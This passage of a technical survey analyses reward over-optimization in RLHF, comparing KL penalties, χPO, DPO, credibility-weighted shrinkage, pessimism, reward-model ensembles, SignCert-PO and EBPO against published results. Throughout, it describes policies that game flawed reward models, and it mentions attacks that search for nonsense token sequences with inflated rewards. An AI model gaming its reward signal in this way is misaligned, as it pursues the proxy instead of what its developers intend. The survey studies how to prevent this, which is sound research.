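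Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example that has four possible responses and n comparisons. The reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a worthless response the rest of the time. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0. In about 14% of cases, neither appears in the data, and the learner has to guess which is which. If it guesses wrong with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.5% of the time and the safe response almost always.

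In this small example, the KL penalty would work with a larger β. At β = 0.14, the policy gives the safe response 94% of the time and loses only about 0.03 in average reward. The paper's appendix supports the stronger claim, that DPO can fail whatever the value of β, with a more elaborate construction.

They also trained a model with one billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each method won, averaged over three runs.

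| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The difference is within the noise at the usual setting (first row). χPO's advantage is that a badly chosen β or too many passes does much less harm, which matters if nobody knows how to choose β. But the same β restrains the policy more in χPO, and its policies did stay closer to the reference model, so rows with equal β don't compare equal penalties. The experiment also used only one amount of data, so it doesn't test the 1/√n schedule.

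χPO never counts the evidence for a particular response. It relies on the reference model's probability as a stand-in, which works if the comparisons come from the reference model. If another model wrote the responses, a low ratio to the reference model no longer means that the data cover a response, and actual counts would be safer. Laroche and colleagues tried something similar by collecting their grid data with random moves. SPIBB still beat its competitors, though it was not completely safe with low thresholds and very small data sets.

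### When plain estimates are enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They fit a reward model in the ordinary way, put its estimates straight into the formula for the optimal policy, and make no allowance for uncertainty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and follow the Bradley-Terry model, this policy comes within ε of the best possible one once the number of comparisons reaches

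n = (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C_ref · log(N/δ)/ε

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, and C_ref measures how well the data cover the reference model, with a value near 1 if the comparisons come from that model. The amount of data n required to reduce the shortfall to ε grows as 1/ε, compared with about 1/ε² in the χPO theorem.

Wu and colleagues include the KL penalty in the goal that defines the best policy. Every candidate policy's probabilities are then within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference model's. Data that cover the reference model therefore cover every candidate to some degree, so no extra caution is necessary.

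The extent of that coverage depends on β, and the constants grow quickly as β falls. The table gives the number that multiplies C_ref · log(N/δ)/ε. The last column is for the more general theorem, which allows preferences that no reward can explain, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

| β | Bradley-Terry | General preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 95,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 2.3 billion |
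| 0.1 | 80 billion | 2 × 10³⁹ |

With ε = 0.1, log(N/δ) = 10 and C_ref = 1, the Bradley-Terry theorem requires about 12,000 comparisons at β = 1 and 8 trillion at β = 0.1. These are upper limits, and plain estimates may need far fewer in practice. The simulations leave this open because Wu and colleagues ran them only at β = 1, with six possible actions. They also tested learners that keep collecting data, and compared plain estimates with optimistic rather than pessimistic ones. Plain estimates did nearly as well as the optimistic ones, which favor uncertain responses.

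### Two measures of success

The example with two rare responses shows how both theorems can hold. At n = 1,000 and β = 1, a learner that guesses wrong gives the worthless rare response only 0.1% of the time. The mistake lowers the penalized objective by less than 0.001, so plain estimates are almost perfect by that measure. However, the policy gives the safe response only 62% of the time, and its average reward is 0.31, compared with 0.5 for always giving the safe response. Huang and colleagues count that gap as a failure, while Wu and colleagues treat it as the intended effect of the penalty.

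A developer has to lower β to close the gap, but the guarantee for plain estimates then fails. If β falls as 1/√n, the factor e^(2/β) becomes e^(2√n), which grows too fast for more data to offset.

The rates differ because the penalty changes how the loss depends on estimation error. Suppose the estimated advantage of B over A is wrong by a small amount d. With the penalty, the policy's log odds are then wrong by d/β, and the penalized objective falls by about p(1 − p) · d²/(2β), where p is B's probability. This loss shrinks as 1/n because d² does. Without a penalty, the developer picks a single response. When the true advantage is about as small as d, the developer often picks the wrong one, and the loss is then about d, which shrinks only as 1/√n.

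The same pattern holds for general preferences. Huang and colleagues proved that when success is measured by the unpenalized goal, no method can succeed on every such problem, however many comparisons it has, even when the data cover the best policy well. Wu and colleagues succeed with the same kind of preferences because they keep the penalty in their goal. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) measures success differently, scoring only the response that the trained policy ranks first, so a policy can score well even if its other probabilities are inaccurate.

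Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, connected the two regimes. They also keep the penalty in the goal, but their method subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each average reward. For S prompts with M possible responses each, its shortfall is roughly

- S·M·C/(β·n) if β is above √(S·M·C/n)
- √(S·M·C/n) if β is below that value

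apart from logarithmic factors. C is here the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference model's. Ji and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. If S·M·C is 100 and n is 10,000, the change comes at β = 0.1. The shortfall is about 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 at β = 0.1, and it stays near 0.1 for any smaller β. The boundary itself falls as 1/√n, at the same rate as the default penalty in χPO.

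Pessimism thus removes the explicit exponential factor. But C can itself be as large as exp(1/β) when the optimal policy strongly favors responses that the reference model rarely gives, so the improvement is smaller than it looks in that case. C is small, and the improvement is real, when the optimal policy keeps to responses that the reference model often gives.

Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, found the same division in problems with H steps. Without pessimism, the data requirement in their theorem includes a factor of exp(H(H + 1)/β), which pessimism removes. The factor is e^(2/β) for one step, as in the theorem of Wu and colleagues, and exceeds 10⁴⁷ for ten steps at β = 1.

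### Shrinkage, pessimism and optimism on one case

Ji and colleagues subtract an allowance of √(4 · log(2·S·M/δ)/n) for a response seen n times. For one prompt with two responses and δ = 0.05, the allowance is larger than the whole range of rewards until n reaches 18, and it is still 0.13 at n = 1,000. A policy trained this way needs a lot of evidence before it favors an unfamiliar response.

The pessimistic reward of Hahami and colleagues is milder: μ − σ²/(2β), for a normal posterior with mean μ and variance σ². To derive it, suppose their adversary lowers the mean by d, at a cost of β times the KL divergence, which is β · d²/(2σ²). The adversary minimizes

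μ − d + β · d²/(2σ²)

The minimum is at d = σ²/β, and substituting it gives μ − σ²/(2β). The optimistic form comes from averaging exp(r/β) over the same posterior. For a normal distribution, that average is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and β times its logarithm is μ + σ²/(2β). As β grows, both forms approach the plain mean. As β falls toward zero, the exact pessimistic reward approaches the lowest value the posterior allows.

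Suppose the estimated advantage of B over A is 1, with a noise variance of 0.5. True advantages vary around zero with a variance of 0.5, and β is 0.25. Then Z = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, the posterior mean is 0.5, and the posterior variance is (1 − 0.5) · 0.5 = 0.25. The adjustment σ²/(2β) is therefore 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Shrinkage gives a reward of 0.5, pessimism gives 0, and optimism gives 1.

The table applies these rewards to a reference model that gives B a probability of 0.2. The last two columns show the change in the penalized objective compared with staying at the reference model. The first of these is the average change over the posterior. The second is the change if B's reward is 0.5 lower than A's, a difference two standard deviations below the posterior mean.

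| Use of uncertainty | Effective reward | Probability of B | Average change | Change in the bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.11 | −0.34 |
| Pessimism | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimism | 1 | 0.93 | +0.05 | −0.68 |

Shrinkage is suited to improving the average result, as the linearity argument for the posterior mean implies. Pessimism is suited to guaranteeing a result, and here it gives up all of the expected gain to avoid the loss. Optimism helps with neither goal when the data are fixed. Here it gives the same result as the raw estimate, because the bonus for uncertainty cancels the shrinkage. Optimism is meant for collecting new data, where it did slightly better than plain estimates in the simulations by Wu and colleagues.

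A developer who answers millions of different prompts has good reason to prefer the average, since errors on separate prompts largely cancel. That reasoning fails if the errors share a source, such as a reward model flaw that affects every prompt in the same way, or if one bad answer could do serious harm. Shrinkage also depends on a sound prior, whereas the allowance in Ji and colleagues' method requires none, which is why it has to be so large.

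## Experiments with a fixed penalty and varying amounts of preference data

If credibility theory is the right picture, a policy should be able to travel usefully farther from its reference model as comparisons accumulate. A simple case gives the expected rate. Suppose that the true rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance τ². Each response's estimated reward rests on n judgments, which add independent normal noise with variance s²/n. The optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by exp(estimate/β), which equals exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β), so it favors responses for being overrated just as strongly as for being good. The average true reward rises by τ²/β, the average error rises from zero to s²/(nβ), and the KL divergence reaches

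(τ² + s²/n) / (2β²)

Multiplying every estimate by Z = n/(n + k) reduces the policy's divergence from the reference model to Z · τ²/(2β²), so the useful divergence grows in proportion to Z. With τ² = 1, k = 20 and β = 0.5, the divergence is 0.4 at n = 5 judgments per response, 1.6 at n = 80, and 2 with unlimited data. Without this weighting, it is 10 at n = 5 and 2.5 at n = 80, so the policy diverges most when the evidence is weakest. When n is below k, the unweighted policy's penalty exceeds its gain in true reward.

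Even then, the true reward in this model always rises as the policy moves away from the reference, though by less than the estimated reward. Experiments have found a fall in true reward, so they test more than the growth rate.

### A large model in place of human judges

These experiments follow the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring a policy's true quality requires many human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a simulated judge. They generated 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response with the higher judge score as preferred, and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized against these models and scored the results with the judge.

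They optimized in two ways. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. Its KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 for N = 1,000. The other way was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the judge's score followed these curves:

- best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

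The constants a and b differ between the methods. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the distance at which true reward peaks. For best-of-N, a − 2b · d = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b), half of what a constant slope of a would give at that distance. For reinforcement learning, a − b · log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance under best-of-N and at about 2.7 times under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

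More comparisons produced higher true scores and less over-optimization, as credibility theory predicts. A clean formula related a and b to the size of the reward model, but not to the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and repeating the same comparisons didn't help. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

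The credibility factor has no such threshold, because n/(n + k) rises fastest with the first observations. A network may first have to learn which features matter before comparisons on one prompt help it predict preferences on another. Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones before they began to improve, but caution that other internal findings at OpenAI contradicted this. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on fresh comparisons resist optimization equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. That favors measuring evidence by accuracy rather than by the number of comparisons.

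Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, β, the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model. The penalty worked like stopping training early. This evidence suggests that β only sets the distance, which a developer could also do by monitoring the KL divergence and stopping at the chosen value. Lambert disagrees, stating that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings.

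### The optimizer's curse

One prompt in the best-of-N runs was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The highest-scoring answer was "A sponge" with 10 samples and a description of a tornado with 100. The small reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the judge's fell from 0.48 to −0.34, so the larger search had found an answer that the reward model overrated.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) analyzed this effect for decisions in general. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which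 averages zero.

If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. This optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. The expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper, which had given 0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation and so made the curse look much milder.

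Replacing each estimate with its posterior mean before choosing reduces the expected disappointment to zero, because the posterior mean is by definition the average true value of an option given the data, and this includes the chosen option. Suppose that three responses have true rewards with a variance of 1 and that a single judgment has a noise variance of 4, so k = 4. With one judgment each, the winner's estimate averages 1.89 and its true reward averages 0.38. With 16 judgments each, the averages are 0.95 and 0.76. Multiplying the estimates by Z, which is 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, gives the true averages exactly.

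Credibility weighting works only if the prior is right. When all options have equal evidence, it corrects the forecast but doesn't change which option is chosen.

Hu and Tang (2026) tested n/(n + k) most directly in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, though they used instructions scored by their results rather than responses compared by raters. Language models repeatedly proposed four rewrites of their own instructions, and Hu and Tang compared each rewrite's score on n test items with its score on held-out items. With 16 test items, the best-scoring rewrite's true advantage over its batch's average was 1% to 51% of the measured advantage, depending on the setting. The credibility formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings and values of n from 8 to 256. It overstated the reliability of scores where a few rewrites had extreme effects.

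Good forecasts did not lead to better final results. In full runs that reused the same test items, shrinkage-based rules did no better than accepting any rewrite with a higher score. Reusing items violates the assumption of independent noise, because the current instruction was chosen partly for its lucky scores on those same items.

### Why the true reward falls

Gao and colleagues derived the credibility factor Z for reward models too. If the estimated reward is the true reward plus independent normal noise, then each extra point of estimated reward adds, on average, Z points of true reward. Since Z is positive, the true reward should keep rising as the estimated reward rises. Such noise therefore can't explain the fall they observed, which they attribute mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward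 model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

The fall counts against using a single Z for all responses, but not against weights that vary with the evidence. Suppose the reward model measures 99% of responses perfectly, and their true rewards have a variance of 1. For the other 1%, the true rewards are all zero and the estimates are pure noise with a variance of 4. As β drops from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.25, the gain in true reward falls from 1.13 to 0.39 to almost nothing, because the policy moves to the badly measured responses. Giving those responses a Z of 0 and the others a Z of 1 removes the fall entirely and raises the gain at β = 0.5 to 2.0. *Iterative Data Smoothing* proves that an ordinary reward fit can over-optimize when data are limited, even if each response has its own reward and no network is involved.

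It is hard to know which responses belong to the 1%. More comparisons of familiar text will not reduce errors on unfamiliar text, as in the earlier example of answers with tables.

### The same hump without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies also get worse when they move far from the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference summaries. As divergence from the reference model grew, win rates rose and then fell. IPO was the least prone to this decline of the three methods, and the smallest model was the most prone of the three sizes.

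The reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape found for best-of-N, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the results are not enough to determine which law applies.

With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The decline could come from the additional comparisons or from the policy moving farther from its reference with every step, and the experiment does not separate the two. A proper test would train policies on different amounts of data and compare them at equal distances from the reference. The earlier finding that repeated passes damage DPO suggests that the extra movement caused the decline, since those passes add no new comparisons.

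Rafailov and colleagues also found that a response's length alone predicted its implied reward better when the penalty was tight (large β). They suggest that a policy kept close to the reference model relies more on simple features such as length. If so, a uniform penalty doesn't restrain well-supported and poorly supported preferences equally.

### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the amount of data over the widest range. Their judge had 70 billion parameters, and their reward models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest true reward that best-of-N could reach with each reward model. They fitted several functions of M, the number of comparisons, to this peak. The table gives the share of variance that each function explained for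 the smallest reward model. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the exact ones.

| Peak gain grows with | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The first two functions are almost impossible to tell apart here, although tests on the larger reward models favored √(log M).

Over the same range, the credibility curve n/(n + k), with k at about 10,000, would match the fitted √(log M) curve with an R² of about 0.98, though it needs one more adjustable constant. If the number of comparisons rose tenfold again, to 3 million, the √(log M) law would add another 30% to the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000, while the credibility curve, nearly flat by then, would add 3%.

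They also differ in what they count. Every response in this experiment appeared in just one comparison, and the data grew by adding prompts. The reward model thus learned about more responses, not more about each one. Aouad and colleagues explain their law in these terms. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, they prove that

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) )

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of compared responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit σ · √(2K) holds even for a perfect reward. The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of that many normal draws lies about √(2 · log(2pM)) standard deviations above the average.

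The useful distance is therefore about log(pM). If p is 0.01, the second limit takes over at K = 5.3 with 10,000 comparisons and at K = 9.9 with a million. This distance grows very slowly but without bound, whereas the credibility-weighted distance levels off at a value set by β. The two differ partly because Aouad and colleagues count only reward and do not penalize distance. Their fits also concern the height of the peak, not its position, and best-of-8,192 cannot go beyond a divergence of about 8. The rule for setting the distance follows from the theorem, and the fits support that rule only indirectly.

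Preference data can also be collected in rounds, each comparing responses from the latest policy. Under the reinforcement learning curve, if a and b stay constant and the distances from each round add up, m rounds should allow m times the peak distance and m times the peak gain. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds, each with preferences on 1,000 prompts, using a simulated judge and a constant, very small penalty. Over-optimization decreased from round to round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third round.

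Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than keeping only the latest or sampling a fixed number from every round, so the amount of data mattered, not just how recent it was. Returns diminished as the data grew, which fits the credibility curve better than the proportional growth in the extrapolation, but four points are too few to distinguish that curve from a logarithm. Restarting each round from the original model was safer than continuing from the latest policy, which often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization.

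### What a simulated judge can and cannot show

With a simulated judge, researchers know the true reward exactly and can easily generate 300,000 labels. They can therefore show that over-optimization happens, how its shape depends on distance, and that more data delay it. But they can't measure k for human raters this way. When labels always follow the judge's score, there is no judgment noise, only noise from the network's learning. Adding artificial noise helps, but Aouad and colleagues drew each error independently, whereas people disagree partly because of lasting differences in taste.

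A judge can also mistake a wrong answer for a good one. On the riddle about holes, best-of-30,000 produced an answer about potholes, and the judge scored it 0.55, above the correct answer. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may share errors, which would hide some over-optimization, and that their design leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what they want.

Lambert describes a check that needs no simulated judge. Developers split their preference data in half, train a reward model on each half, optimize a policy against one model and score it with the other. This exposes errors that come from a limited sample, but not errors that both halves share, such as a bias toward long answers. The DPO experiments also avoid simulated labels, since people compared the summaries in the training data, but they use GPT-4 to judge the results.

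### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal distribution in these calculations makes very large errors extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They proved that if the estimated reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average estimate at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

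If the chance of an estimated reward above t is 1/t³, a policy that follows the reference model 99% of the time, and otherwise gives responses with estimates above 1,000, raises the average estimate by at least 10 with a divergence of 0.15. If it gives responses with estimates above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, the gain is still at least 10, and the divergence is 0.002. With normally distributed rewards, a gain of 10 standard deviations requires a divergence of 50. If the huge estimates are all errors, a policy that favors them is no better than the reference model, however strictly the developer limits the divergence.

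Multiplying every reward by the credibility factor Z doesn't help, because a heavy-tailed reward is still heavy-tailed after scaling. The linear credibility formula is the wrong approximation when true quality has light tails and errors have heavy ones. An extreme estimate is then almost certainly an error, so the correct posterior mean goes back toward the average. Capping the reward is cruder, but it also prevents the problem.

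The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues show that true quality then grows without bound as the penalty weakens, provided it has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and the hump in the experiments suggests that it often fails.

The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found rewards close to normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, far too little to justify a divergence of 13.

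In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters under a KL penalty with β = 1. The score from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed. With Rényi divergences of order 2 and above, which penalize large probability ratios more heavily, the score mostly rose and leveled off.

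This transformation keeps every response in the same order, so the altered reward model picks the same winner as the original in every comparison, and measuring its accuracy on held-out pairs would not reveal the change. Zhang and colleagues stress that ordinary reward models don't look heavy-tailed on familiar prompts. But they also tested attacks that search directly for token sequences with abnormally high rewards, some of which were nonsense. In these tests too, the Rényi penalties kept the trained reward closer to an outside evaluator's score than the KL penalty did.

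## Experiments that adjust the penalty or the reward case by case

Many training methods vary the penalty, the reward or the size of an update from case to case. These methods respond to different quantities, though researchers often describe them as responding to uncertainty or evidence. The quantities include disagreement among reward models, the number of attempts at a prompt, the size of a reward gap, the policy's current accuracy, and its distance from the reference model. Credibility theory requires a measure of how much data supports an estimate. The number of attempts measures this directly, disagreement among reward models measures it partly, and the other quantities mostly measure something else.

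### Disagreement among reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that developers train on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Its members should agree where the data settle the reward, and they can diverge where the data don't. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining their scores:

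- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus λ times the variance among members

The last rule has the same form as the pessimistic reward μ − σ²/(2β), with λ in place of 1/(2β). Suppose three reward models give response A scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and response B scores of 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0. Ranking by the plain average puts B ahead, 2.5 to 2.0. Ranking by the lowest score puts A ahead, 1.9 to 1.0, and so does the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, by about 2.0 to 1.4.

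Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimization in tests with a simulated judge. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and that both kinds beat a single reward model. But policies still exploited some errors because every member made them.

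Adding members to an ensemble doesn't reduce the errors they share. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with a variance of 0.5 and an individual part with a variance of 0.3. The average of three members has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.3/3 = 0.6, and the average of 100 members has 0.503. The expected disagreement between members is 0.3 in both cases, so it reflects only the errors that averaging removes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that the true reward would produce if the members are unbiased, and the one that the biased reward would produce if they share a bias.

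Ensembles also require developers to train and run several models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model. The estimate uses a matrix built from that model's training data, so it can depend on which features the comparisons covered. It is close to the posterior variance needed to calculate a credibility factor, but AdvPO uses it to make rewards pessimistic.

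### How easily an update could change direction

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) adjusts individual updates with a method called SignCert-PO. The method builds on a common procedure in which the training program samples eight responses to a prompt, scores them, and subtracts the group's average from each score to get that response's advantage, A. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error in the sign moves the policy the wrong way.

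A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of features h by a list of weights w. A response's advantage is therefore w · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the average of the group's features. If the weights are wrong by a vector of length at most ε, the advantage changes by at most ε times the length of h − h̄. The smallest error that could flip the sign is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst case, which works out as

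A · (1 − ε/Δ)

Suppose two responses are both a distance of 4 from the average features, and ε is 0.1. The first has an advantage of 2, so its Δ is 0.5 and it keeps 80% of its advantage. The second has an advantage of 0.3, so its Δ is 0.075 and its weight is −0.33, and training slightly lowers its probability instead of raising it.

Ono and colleagues trained small open models to summarize Reddit posts and to follow general instructions (the AlpacaFarm benchmark). A stronger model acted as a simulated judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the final policy's answer to the data set's reference answer. The ensemble has three members and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of their scores.

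| Task and model | Before training | Fixed β | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
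| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

They also tested a method that restricts the policy to responses the original model could plausibly produce. It had the highest score of any method for summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, at 78.3%, but scored below SignCert-PO everywhere else.

### Why the ensemble scored 6.1%

The gap between SignCert-PO and the ensemble is by far the largest in the first row, where the ensemble left the model worse than before training. The size of the ensemble's members, 410 million parameters each, was not the reason, since members with a billion parameters gave 5.9%.

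Shared errors are a more likely cause. A sample summary from the ensemble's policy keeps repeating the word "help", and the judge scored it −16.6, compared with −1.3 for the SignCert-PO summary of the same post. If all three members overrated such text, they agreed about it, so the penalty for disagreement was close to zero. Ono and colleagues don't report the members' separate scores, so this remains an inference. Three members also measure disagreement poorly. The relative error of their variance is 100%, by the same calculation that gave 71% for five members. The paper lists the settings tried for each of the other methods, but none for the strength of the ensemble's penalty.

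Measuring at the end of training exaggerates some of the gaps. With the fixed β, the Pythia 1B policy reached 55.8% partway through training before falling to 21.0%. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. A developer who stopped each run at its best point would see a difference of about 6 points between these two methods, not 39. Ono and colleagues give no peak for the ensemble. But stopping at the right moment requires a trustworthy judge, so a method that doesn't collapse has practical value.

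Retraining the reward model at intervals, so that it stayed accurate on the policy's new responses, helped almost as much. When Ono and colleagues did this, the fixed β ended at 57.6% and SignCert-PO at 62.3%.

SignCert-PO's success only weakly supports weighting by evidence, because the method hardly measures evidence. A variant that ignored the features and used only the size of the advantage scored 54.3%, achieving 85% of the full method's improvement over the fixed β. This variant subtracts the same amount from the size of every advantage, so most of the benefit came from discounting or reversing updates with small advantages. SignCert-PO also sets ε so that a chosen share of each batch gets a negative weight. That share was 40% in the best Pythia 1B runs, and the rule would reverse 40% of updates no matter how many comparisons the reward model had learned from.

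If caution mainly makes up for missing evidence, its benefit should shrink as comparisons accumulate. Ono and colleagues varied the number of comparisons and retuned β each time. The table shows their summarization results, using the best of six settings for SignCert-PO.

| Comparisons | Pythia 1B, fixed β | Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO | Qwen2.5 1.5B, fixed β | Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
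| 116,000 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| 580,000 | 63.3 | 68.0 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| 1.2 million | 55.3 | 77.9 | 94.3 | 95.7 |
| 2.3 million | 64.1 | 56.1 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

Ono and colleagues emphasize that the largest gain for Pythia comes with the least data, but as the data increases, the gain falls, rises and then turns into a loss. They conclude that the method does no harm when the reward model is reliable. The loss in the last Pythia row seems to contradict this, though they suspect that the reward model had overfitted by then. For Qwen, the differences are small and do not appear to shrink as the data increases. All rows after the first come from single runs.

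Ono and colleagues also derive a version that would account for the amount of evidence. It divides the advantage by its posterior standard deviation, which shrinks for features that many comparisons have tested. They report no experiment with this version, which, unlike SignCert-PO, needs the reward model's training data. They point out that the posterior mean of the advantage is the ordinary advantage, so averaging over this uncertainty would leave training unchanged, which agrees with the earlier linearity argument. The large gain from an extra adjustment therefore suggests that the reward model's scores were far from a correct posterior mean on the responses that the policy came to favor.

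### Shrinkage by the number of attempts

*EBPO* uses the actuarial formula almost unchanged. As described earlier, its training baseline mixes a prompt's average score with the policy's success rate over all prompts. If the model makes G attempts at the prompt, the overall success rate gets the weight

(σ²/G) / (σ²/G + τ²)

Here σ² is the variance of scores within a prompt and τ² is the variance between prompts. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by G/τ² gives k/(G + k), where k = σ²/τ². This is 1 − Z, the weight an insurer gives to the collective rate.

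Suppose σ² is 0.2 and τ² is 0.05, so k = 4. With four attempts, the overall success rate gets half the weight, and with 32 attempts it gets 11%. If the model fails all four attempts at a prompt, the usual baseline, the prompt's own average, is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the overall success rate is 60%, EBPO's baseline is 0.3, and each failed attempt gets an advantage of −0.3 before rescaling. If the overall rate is 10%, the advantage is only −0.05, because failure was expected.

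Unlike Bühlmann and Straub, EBPO estimates τ² with the raw variance of the prompt averages. It doesn't subtract the noise, because subtraction can give a negative number. In the example, the raw variance with four attempts would be 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, and the overall rate would get a weight of 0.33 instead of 0.5. The method therefore shrinks too little, especially when there are few attempts.

The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with GRPO, which uses the unshrunken average.

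| Attempts per prompt | EBPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 54.3 |
| 16 | 64.6 | 63.2 |
| 32 | 62.4 | 62.9 |

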